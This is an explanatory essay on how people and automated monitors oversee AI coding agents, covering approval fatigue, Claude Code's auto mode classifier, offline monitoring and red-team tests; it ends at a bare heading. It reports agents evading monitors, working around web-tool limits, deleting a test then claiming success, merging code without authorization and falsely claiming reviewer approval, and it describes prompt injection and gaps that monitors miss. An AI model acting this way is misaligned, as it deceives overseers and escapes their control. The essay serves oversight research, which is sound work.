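*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents run directly by Anthropic's employees worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organization the ratio was 19 to 1, according to PyTorchKR's detailed Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). The researchers counted the time agents spent generating text and using tools, left out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumed a 40-hour week for people. They counted each subagent's time separately, so ten subagents running for an hour add ten agent hours, and the ratio overstates how many separate jobs each person has to follow.

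Agents had already overtaken people in March, but by a broader count. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report, the March count included agents running autonomously, whereas the August figure covers only those that employees directed.

About 80 per cent of the time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person. One employee described the experience as "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

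Reading everything the agents write would be impossible for many employees. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the study's estimates of how long it would take to read one week's output:

| Department | Hours of reading |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

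Reading everything an agent produces in a week would take an engineer more than the 168 hours in that week. In a 40-hour working week, an engineer can read less than a tenth of it. Not all of it needs to be read, but a person or a program has to choose which parts the engineer reads.

Employees responded by spending more of their effort managing agents. The study calls this "meta-work", which includes writing instructions for agents, planning and reviewing their work, and building dashboards to monitor them. Its share of employees' interactive sessions rose from 10 to 22 per cent. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026) gives the 22 per cent as a share of employees' time, but an automated classifier produced it by sorting 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. Chats vary in length, so the share of working time could be quite different.

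### How far to trust the 80 per cent

The study covers only Anthropic, which makes the agents and has an interest in showing how much work they do. Bot Mutiny, summarizing a Guardian article, reports that outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing ahead of Anthropic's expected stock market listing. Anthropic published only charts and totals, so outsiders can't reproduce the results.

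The 80 per cent figure is also hard to interpret. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it as a share of elapsed time, which may include nights if it means time on the clock. If an agent asks a question at 6 pm and gets an answer at 9 am the next day, that 15-hour wait would be 80 per cent of a session in which everything else took 3 hours and 45 minutes.

The finite-source model also suggests that the queue isn't the whole explanation. At the rates in the example, one reviewer would need about 33 agents before the agents spent 80 per cent of their time waiting, and the typical employee probably didn't have that many. Much of the waiting probably happened while employees were asleep or in meetings, or after agents had finished a task and needed another. More approval capacity wouldn't shorten these waits.

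Removing human approval doesn't eliminate waiting, either. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed an overnight run in which one Claude Code agent acted as manager and approved the plans of others. They built 11 features for a phone app in 14.6 hours, one at a time, but the model was working for only 26 per cent of that time. The rest included builds, tests and checks on a simulated phone. Anthropic counts the time tools take as agent work, so the 26 per cent isn't comparable with its figures. After Blahunka made a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features.

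Hochstein's more basic objection is that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A company doesn't lose much when a program sits idle overnight. The best evidence that delays do matter comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports on a setting that replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. Among business customers who adopted it, users of the setting submitted about 25 per cent more code changes. However, keen users may have been more likely to turn it on, and more changes don't necessarily mean more valuable work.

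### Which requests come first

When a person is short of time, it matters which request they read first, but agents give them little help in choosing. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compares agents to a group of children in which one who wants a juice box opened sounds just as alarmed as another who is bleeding.

Sorting requests by urgency would get the urgent ones answered much sooner. Suppose one in ten requests to the reviewer with six agents is urgent, and the reviewer always answers those first. Urgent requests then take about 3 minutes on average instead of 15. The others take 16.3 minutes, only slightly longer than before, because few requests are urgent. But if every agent marks all its requests as urgent, they average 15 minutes again. A person or a rule about the type of action should therefore assign the label, rather than the agent making the request.

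### What people approve and what they turn off

Human reviewers can seem to keep up with agents' requests because they approve them without reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of these commands are probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a person who approves everything is right 99.9 per cent of the time and rarely sees a reason to slow down.

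The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people examine plans more closely. This is plausible, but some of the gap must come from what users are asked to approve. A user can reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, but they seldom have a reason to prefer a different way of listing files.

In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt for approval, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic found that 5 per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. The second permission is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files, send data or run any other command.

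A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Asking for approval too often can therefore give less protection than asking rarely, because people turn the prompts off.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To test how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a special test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

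Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The two overlapped almost completely:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

If a person and the automated check both had to approve a command before it ran, they would have stopped 943 commands, 6 more than the automated check alone. A person who reviews everything therefore adds almost no protection against commands like these. They could add more against other harmful commands, such as one that looks harmless but conflicts with something only they know.

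Testers also did worse as they saw more prompts. They refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who clicked through without reading may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the effect.

If five agents each sent 6 approval prompts an hour, a reviewer would reach 50 prompts in 1 hour and 40 minutes. In the queueing models, the reviewer works at the same rate and with the same care all day, so the models overestimate what a person can handle.

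The size of the result is harder to apply to real work. The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer on a live project, but people who know they are being assessed usually try harder. It is unclear which effect is larger, and each person saw only one dangerous prompt. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, because it designed and published the study while making the automated check its default. Even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss more than half.

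Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that constant approval requests don't make people safe. But Willison notes that the automated check still missed 11 per cent of the commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results.

Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in material that it reads. For example, a software package might include a note telling agents to download some model files before running its tests. The download command looks routine, but it runs a malicious program that steals the user's data. Willison doesn't see how any version of the automated check could stop this, and a person would probably approve the command too. He therefore prefers to limit the data and tools an agent can reach, so that a wrong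 approval does little harm.

Anthropic makes an exception for high-stakes changes to live systems, where it still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. Given how the testers did, this advice makes sense only if such reviews are rare enough for people to give each one proper attention.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem goes deeper than tired reviewers. They sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer", and the argument runs roughly as follows:

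1. To catch an agent's mistakes, a person needs attention, an understanding of the current situation, and skill at the task itself.
2. People keep these abilities by using them. An agent does the task for them and leaves them with a stream of approvals, most of them routine.
3. Their abilities therefore decline as they rely on the agent more.
4. A more capable agent needs help less often, so the cases that do need a person are the rare and difficult ones, for which the person is by then badly prepared.

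The argument extends Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation. Language models may add a new feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents, they reward whatever led a tired person to approve quickly. Training could then favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval even more likely.

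Mitchell and colleagues blame current designs more than the people who use them. Users have to pursue their own goals while acting as safety inspectors, and the software shows them many intermediate steps at the agent's pace. In one study they cite, experienced developers coped by taking shortcuts. They treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

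The evidence for short-term inattention is strong, and Anthropic's experiment adds to it, but the evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment, and they rely partly on studies of other activities, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A tester whose performance falls after 50 prompts may recover after a break. Testing for a lasting loss would require following the same reviewers for months and comparing them with people who still did the work by hand.

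One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that authorizing an agent's actions as a plan unfolds is more demanding than judging search results, and they doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Another objection is that better explanations would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people seldom read explanations closely, and that a fluent explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. The reply about explanations seems stronger, because a longer explanation also takes up more of people's scarce attention.

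### Measuring and protecting attention

Many of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose require more effort from reviewers at chosen moments. A reviewer might have to write down their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or choose between several options instead of clicking yes or no. Other remedies change the reviewer's working conditions. Organizations can rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, have reviewers regularly do the task without AI, and make sure the person who approves a change doesn't benefit from its approval. People may dislike these measures, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users prefer systems that let them rely on AI too much.

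An organization can also check whether its reviewers are paying attention. If they spend less time on each request over time while approving just as many, they have probably stopped reading. A more direct test is to plant errors among the real requests and count how many the reviewers catch, as Anthropic did once with each tester.

A handful of planted errors is enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 90 per cent of them and a careless one catches 13.6 per cent, the same rate as Anthropic's testers. If the organization plants five errors and gives a break or retraining to anyone who catches two or fewer, it will identify 98 per cent of careless reviewers and wrongly flag only about 1 per cent of careful ones. Distinguishing reviewers with more similar skills takes many more planted errors. The planted commands must never run, and they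 should resemble real dangers so that reviewers don't learn to spot the test.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that these measurements are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on them. Someone judged on time spent per request can leave the window open longer. Zhu and Cai make the related point that a button for taking over from an agent doesn't prove that anyone has effective control.

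### Matching approval to risk and reversibility

If attention is scarce, people should focus it where a mistake would do the most harm. One common proposal is to set approval requirements by how risky, sensitive and hard to undo each action is, and to relax them as an agent proves reliable. Under such a policy, an agent could edit its own copy of a file without approval but would have to ask before sending customer data to another company.

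This uses people's time better than asking them about everything, but it may not shorten the queue much. The reversibility policy that Waghmare and Sufi tested required approval about as often as a rule that required it before every write.

A fixed list of risky actions also misses risks that depend on other agents, as in the backup example, so the rule has to account for pending requests as well as the type of action.

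An agent's good record is weak grounds for ceasing to require human approval when the possible harm is rare and severe. After 300 requests in a row without harm, one can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 1 per cent of such requests are harmful. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 are harmful takes about 30,000 harmless requests in a row. An agent making 6 requests an hour around the clock would need almost seven months to reach that number. By then its developer may have replaced the model, and the old record may not apply to the new one.

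### Action, batch, plan or commit

An approval gate can cover one action, a batch of related actions, a plan, or the final commit that makes finished work visible to others. Larger units mean fewer interruptions, but whichever unit is chosen, there is something the reviewer doesn't see.

| Unit of approval | What the reviewer sees | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | One command or change before it runs | Its purpose, its part in a longer sequence, and other agents' requests |
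| Batch | Several related actions and their joint result | A bad item among good ones, and steps that leave no trace in the result |
| Plan | The intended approach before work starts | What the agent actually does |
| Final commit | The finished work before others can use it | Effects that have already left the system |

A reviewer who approves single actions can stop each one before it has any effect, so this is the safest unit of approval for actions that can't be undone. But a command such as "run the setup script" gives little information about what the script contains. The reviewer may also approve requests from two agents that are harmful only in combination, as in the example of the published customer records.

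**Batches.** Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical piece of work and then showing the reviewer all the changes together, which makes it easier to judge how they fit. But a list of changes shows only the net difference, so it will omit a file that the agent created, uploaded and then deleted.

Batching requests also doesn't save time unless it reduces the total reading. Suppose the reviewer with six agents groups requests in tens, and each group takes 15 minutes to answer instead of the 1.5 minutes for a single request. The reviewer is just as busy as before, but the mean time to an answer rises from 15 minutes to 2.5 hours, because each group waits behind others that take ten times as long to answer. If the reviewer can read a group in 9 minutes because the changes make more sense together, the mean time is about 20 minutes, and the agents stop to ask only a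 tenth as often.

**Plans.** A person can review a plan before the agent starts, when changing direction wastes little work. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people use this opportunity. But the agent may not follow an approved plan, and a plan to "remove unused files" leaves the agent to decide which files are unused. Plans also go out of date as other agents change the things the plans refer to. The harness can reduce the risk by turning the plan into enforceable limits, such as a list of folders the agent may change, and sending anything outside those limits back to a person.

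When reviewers approve **final commits**, they judge what the agent made. Anthropic describes customers that already work this way. At Nuro, research agents run overnight and have finished pull requests (proposed code changes) ready for review by morning. At Adobe, engineers receive finished pull requests for pages on the company's website.

Review at the commit comes too late to stop emails or leaks earlier in the task, unless the system held them in an outbox. Finished work can also be too large to read carefully. If 20 agents each have a pull request ready at 9 am and each takes half an hour to review, one person working without a break will finish at 7 pm. Merging the first one changes the code that the other 19 build on, so the reviewer may have to check some of them again.

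It isn't clear which unit catches the most harm. Anthropic's rates for prompts and plans count rejections, not mistakes caught, and its experiment tested only single commands. But the units fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. Suppose a job has 60 actions, two of which send emails. At 90 seconds each, approving every action takes 90 minutes. If reviewing the plan takes 5 minutes, the two emails together take 3 and the finished work takes 20, the total is 28 minutes, with 4 interruptions instead of 60. The other 58 actions still need a sandbox or a private copy, since nobody will look at them until the end.

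When several agents share state, the reviewer should also see their finished work together. In the canary case, a reviewer could have approved both agents' plans and every action in them. Only someone who compared the new canary with the repaired service could have seen the mistake.

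## Automated checks before an action and review after it

People can't read everything that a large group of agents writes, so programs, usually other language models, do most of the checking. A blocking check is an automated review that finishes before an action runs and can stop it. After-the-fact review, also called offline monitoring, inspects actions that have already run.

A blocking check can prevent harm, but every action has to wait for it. If an agent makes a call every 20 seconds and the check takes 2 seconds, the agent makes about 9 per cent fewer calls. The check is also limited to what has happened so far. When an agent copies a customer table into a temporary folder, it isn't yet clear whether the agent will analyse the table there or upload it somewhere.

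After-the-fact review doesn't slow the agent down and covers the whole run, including the upload, but it happens after the table has been posted on someone's website. It works best for harm that becomes visible only over many steps and can still be repaired. Holding messages and payments in an outbox helps, because even a slow reviewer can act before they are sent.

### Detection lag and exposure

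Detection lag is the time between a harmful action and the moment an overseer learns of it. The number of actions that a group of agents takes in that time is its exposure:

exposure = *N* × *r* × *L*,

where *N* is the number of agents, *r* is the number of actions each takes per minute, and *L* is the lag in minutes. With 20 agents, 3 actions a minute and a lag of 10 minutes, the exposure is 600 actions.

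Only 30 of the 600 come from the agent that caused the harm. Someone has to check the other 570 because any of them may have built on the harmful change. The formula therefore gives the amount of work to inspect, which can exceed the amount damaged. If every agent works in its own copy of the files, most of the 570 no longer need checking.

Much of the lag may come from waiting for a human reviewer rather than from the monitor. Suppose a monitor scans the logs every 10 minutes, so an action waits 5 minutes on average to be scanned. The monitor takes 1 minute to read the log, and its warning then waits 15 minutes for a busy reviewer. In those 21 minutes the agents take 1,260 actions, plus whatever they do before a stop command arrives. Scanning continuously would save only 5 of the 21 minutes. Letting the monitor pause the agents by itself would save 15, but then every false alarm would also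 stop them.

### How Claude Code's auto mode judges a call

Claude Code's auto mode is a blocking check. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, a tool call goes through these steps:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run immediately. So do calls that match a narrow rule the user has written. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.
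2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, since the user can review them later in version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, which is a language model that decides whether to allow or block the call. This includes shell commands, web requests, outside tools and requests to start subagents. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no without any reasoning, under an instruction to block if in doubt.
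4. If the quick answer is to block, the model goes through the same material again, this time with careful reasoning, and makes the final decision.
5. A blocked call goes back to the agent with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way, not a way around the block.
6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. If it is running without a user to ask, it ends the process.

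Another program scans the results of tool calls for hidden instructions and warns the agent if it finds something suspicious.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. Including both made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped.

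The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block, such as destroying data, switching off logs, or changing jobs the agent didn't create. It treats anything the user hasn't asked for as unauthorized. In one example, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster and tried to delete the one with the closest name. Auto mode would block the deletion because the job might have belonged to someone else.

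These choices make sense for one agent, but they miss much of what goes wrong between agents. Two agents in a shared folder can overwrite each other's work because edits inside the project skip the classifier. In the canary case, the classifier would have received agent B's command to create the canary, but not the tool results that showed which image the other services were using. Anthropic has since filled one such gap by giving the classifier the repository's current Git status before a command that could discard uncommitted work. That status could reveal changes left by another agent.

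Auto mode also checks work as it passes between agents. Inside a subagent, the lead agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so any task looks authorized. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts and can refuse it. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, in case something it read misled it. By then the actions have run, so the classifier can only attach a warning to the results.

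### False alarms and misses

Anthropic tested the March version on calls from its own employees' sessions, on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real calls | Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | Misses on 1,000 artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

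The second look removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 per cent is only about 9 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but had mistaken something the user said for permission. For example, "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite the branch's history.

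The limit of three blocks is useful because false alarms are rare. If they were independent, the chance of three in a row somewhere in 1,000 harmless calls would be about 1 in 15,000. In practice they cluster, but three blocks in a row still suggest that either the agent keeps trying something dangerous or the classifier keeps misreading a legitimate task, and both are good reasons to ask a person.

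Blocking an action before it runs is most valuable when the action is fast, large and can't be undone. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A reviewer who learned of them 10 minutes later could have done little except restart the jobs.

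### Flagged sessions and artificial attacks

To see how auto mode performs in real use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for how much harm the agent did, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harm score of 7 means something such as deleting rows from a live database.

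Harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, with a severity of 7 or above, appeared in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

However, these are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, with severe harm in 10 of each. If the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would almost exactly match Anthropic's figures, even though the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode sessions might attract more flags because they run longer. The bias could also go the other way and hide some of auto mode's advantage. Users also choose their own mode, and those who approve each step by hand may be doing riskier work.

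The result does agree with the experiment on 1,053 testers, but Anthropic designed both comparisons.

Outsiders played a larger part in the red-team test, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that had got past the classifier. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those that the earlier version had caught.

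Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The result on the withheld attacks is better evidence of progress, since Anthropic had studied the others while making its changes. Anthropic acknowledges that neither result measures the miss rate in everyday use. Everyday mistakes may not be easier to catch, even though the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The March version missed a larger share of real overreaching actions than of artificial leaks, perhaps because an agent that is trying to help leaves fewer signs that something is wrong.

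### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review. In July, Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test both products on 72 scenarios in which the agent came across hidden instructions, running each scenario 10 times. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| | No permission checks | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
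| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Claude did better, but the test provides little evidence about auto mode because there were almost no attacks left for it to stop. Auto-review made the larger measurable difference, preventing about 69 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Its remaining failures were probably due in large part to how easily the underlying model was fooled.

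The scenarios may not be typical either. The attackers had tuned them against an older Claude model, and the test left out the protections in each company's own browser tools. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic notes that the new version could change them.

### How companies review their own agents

AI companies use agents for much of their own research, including work on training and safety. According to the Apollo Research post *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of these internal agents.

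*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, describes offline monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI, the only two companies that, to GovAI's knowledge, have published anything about the practice. After the agents have acted, a separate model reads the transcripts and flags suspicious activity. Further filters may then discard some of the flagged transcripts. People examine the rest, judge whether the activity is concerning and decide what to do.

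Filters are hard to avoid because harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor has the error rates of auto mode's March version. In a million actions, it would flag 83 harmful ones and about 4,000 harmless ones. A person spending 90 seconds on each would need about 102 hours to review them all. False alarms are a bigger problem in later review, where each one takes up someone's attention, than in a blocking check, where the agent only has to retry.

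Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitoring by writing transcripts that contain the kind of harm an agent might do and checking whether the monitor flags them. GovAI argues that the published results don't let outsiders judge the whole process. Anthropic reports how often the monitor flags these transcripts, but not how many get through the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

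The losses at each stage compound. Suppose monitors cover 90 per cent of an agent's activity and flag 90 per cent of the harmful transcripts they read. Filters then pass on half of the flagged transcripts, and reviewers recognize the harm in 80 per cent of those. Only about 32 per cent of the harm leads to any response, although the company could truthfully report that its monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful transcripts it reads.

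GovAI therefore recommends that companies publish four figures:

- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of artificial attacks that reach a human reviewer
- the share of those that the reviewer escalates
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also recommends making the artificial attacks resemble real ones, because the two middle figures mean little otherwise. The breakdown by type of deployment matters because a company could monitor 99 per cent of all outputs and still miss every action by the few agents that can change its training systems. The time lag is needed to estimate exposure from a detection rate, since a monitor that catches every attack after a week allows far more damage than one that catches most of them within a minute.

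Review may find a problem only months after the action. *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that in January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 collected login details from other organizations' real systems during a misconfigured test. Anthropic later reviewed 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and missed the case, then found it in a second search of about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic published its first report on such incidents on July 30 and another on September 9, so the lag was probably more than six months. The first search covered about 0.03 per cent as many transcripts as the second, so it could have missed the case even with a perfect monitor.

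Review can also find actions too late to prevent them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects, but it had to notify government agencies whose websites were involved.

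### Anthropic's oversight measurements

In September 2026, Anthropic began to publish some of the numbers that GovAI asks for. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) links the interest in oversight to agents that delegate dozens of separate tasks to subagents.

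The oversight part measures coverage (the share of agents' actions that pass through a monitor), how quickly review happens, and how often cases are escalated. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary, gives these figures for August:

| Measurement | Figure for August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents active at once on the most used internal platform | About 30,000 |
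| Actions that pass through a monitor | 100% |
| Actions blocked | 0.002% |
| Reviews by a person | About 50 a week |

Full coverage is an achievement with so many agents, and it rules out the kind of gap that let the January incident through. But it doesn't show how much the monitors catch. A blocking rate of one in 50,000 could mean that agents rarely do anything dangerous or that monitors rarely detect it. That rate is also 200 times lower than the rate at which auto mode's March version gave false alarms on employees' calls, so the two rates probably count different kinds of blocks.

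People review a tiny fraction of what the agents do. If each of the 30,000 agents took 3 actions a minute around the clock, the monitors would block about 18,000 actions a week. Even if all 50 reviews were of blocked actions, people would see only one block in 360. The agents would also take 900,000 actions during a 10-minute lag. This rate is an assumption, but the conclusion holds at any realistic rate. Oversight therefore depends almost entirely on the monitors being right without human help.

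To verify the oversight figures, Park writes, outsiders would need to know the rate at which the monitors detect known misbehaviour, and an independent team would need to attack the system. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. That would be a big change from the review of part of Anthropic's August risk report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and their risks. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto what they wrote. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, write that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions didn't change.

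monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that such evaluators test particular claims, including that monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would detect an agent running outside the company's control, and that the monitors themselves deserve trust. The last claim is there because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, which may share the faults of the agents they watch.

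### What people find in an agent's record

When a case does reach a person, they have to find the error in a long record of what the agent did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people do this with a web-browsing agent. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, each person had the agent do three tasks at the same time. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 results were wrong. In six cases, the agent failed to find the price for children and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed this, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

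The researchers then compared ways to summarize the record. People recognized 39 per cent of wrong answers when shown a flow chart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when shown a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the designs, but it is consistent with people's explanations. Many accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach seemed reasonable, though a reasonable approach can still include a bad step.

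In the last study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record and linked each item to the evidence. They compared this version with the ordinary display on tasks that had definite answers.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

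The small rise in correct judgments came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old display and nobody rejected with the new one. People didn't find more errors with the new display, since the published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either one. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in error detection, and the effect on confidence is uncertain too. But an overseer who misses nearly half the errors and feels more confident is a poor final safeguard. The researchers also wrote the checklists by hand, so an automatic version might do worse.

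### What programs find in past sessions

A model can search thousands of sessions that nobody has time to read. Zhang's team did this for Transluce, a research organization that studies AI behaviour, in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026). They searched 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. They looked for overselling, where an agent claims more success than it achieved, and monitor evasion, where an agent weakens the review of its work without permission.

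The team wrote detailed criteria with a model's help, corrected them by hand, and had a language model apply them to each session. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product.

| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |
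| Overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

In one session, an agent assigned to convert a set of tests deleted one it couldn't convert, then reported that the tests had been converted. In others, agents merged code into the main branch without authorization, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

False claims of approval are especially worrying when agents work in groups, because an agent that receives one may act on it, and nothing in its own transcript will look wrong. In principle, a harness can catch this with a simple check of the reviewing agent's transcript for the approval.

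Rates this low still matter with many agents. If 1.9 per cent of sessions contain a severe case, independently of each other, a group of 20 sessions has a 32 per cent chance of containing at least one. However, the difference between the two collections shows how much the rate depends on who uses the agents and for what. That difference doesn't show which models behave better, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of tasks. The team also took particular care to avoid false alarms in severe cases, which may have led the judge to miss some.

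### Harm spread over several agents

All these methods check one transcript or one call at a time, so they miss harm that comes from a combination of routine tasks. For example, one agent might copy customer records into a folder that another agent publishes. If each agent had its own monitor, both monitors would correctly report nothing unusual.

Weak signs can also add up across a group of agents, but only someone who looks at the whole group will notice. Suppose 5 per cent of normal sessions include a request to an unfamiliar web address. One such request isn't worth a person's time. But if 8 of 20 agents make one within the same hour, the chance of a coincidence is about 3 in a million. Something has probably influenced all eight. It could be a web page with hidden instructions, but it may also be harmless, such as a new software package they all had to install.

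A monitor for the group would need several things that a monitor for one agent doesn't:

- **A joint record.** It has to include reads as well as writes, say which agent made each one and who started that agent, and preserve the order in which the agents could have influenced each other.
- **The shared objects.** Twenty agents form 190 pairs, but 30,000 form about 450 million, so comparing every pair is impractical. Sorting the record by file, database or account brings together only the agents that touched the same thing.
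- **Rules about totals and combinations.** These might limit how much the group may delete in a day, or forbid publishing any folder that contains customer records.
- **The origin of data.** The monitor has to know that the published folder contains records from the customer table, even if the agent that published it never opened them.

The last requirement conflicts with the design of auto mode, which keeps tool results away from the classifier because an attacker may have written them. A harness could resolve this by sending labels, rather than the text itself, to the monitor. After an agent reads the customer table, the harness would label everything the agent writes as possibly containing customer data. But the agent may go on to write many harmless files, and labeling them all would cause too many false alarms.

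A group monitor can become a bottleneck if it has to check every call before the call runs. Twenty agents that each make 3 calls a minute produce one call a second. If each check takes a second, a single checker has no time to spare and the queue grows. Running several checkers in parallel solves this, but two of them could then each approve one of the deletions in the backup example. The slow part of each check can run in parallel, but the last step, which compares the call with other approved calls and records it, has to happen one call at a time.

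Auto mode's checks on subagents are a step towards group monitoring because they follow a task from one agent to another. But they cover only the handoffs between a lead agent and its subagent, so two subagents that damage each other's work would each pass the check made when they return their results.

### Weakening monitorability

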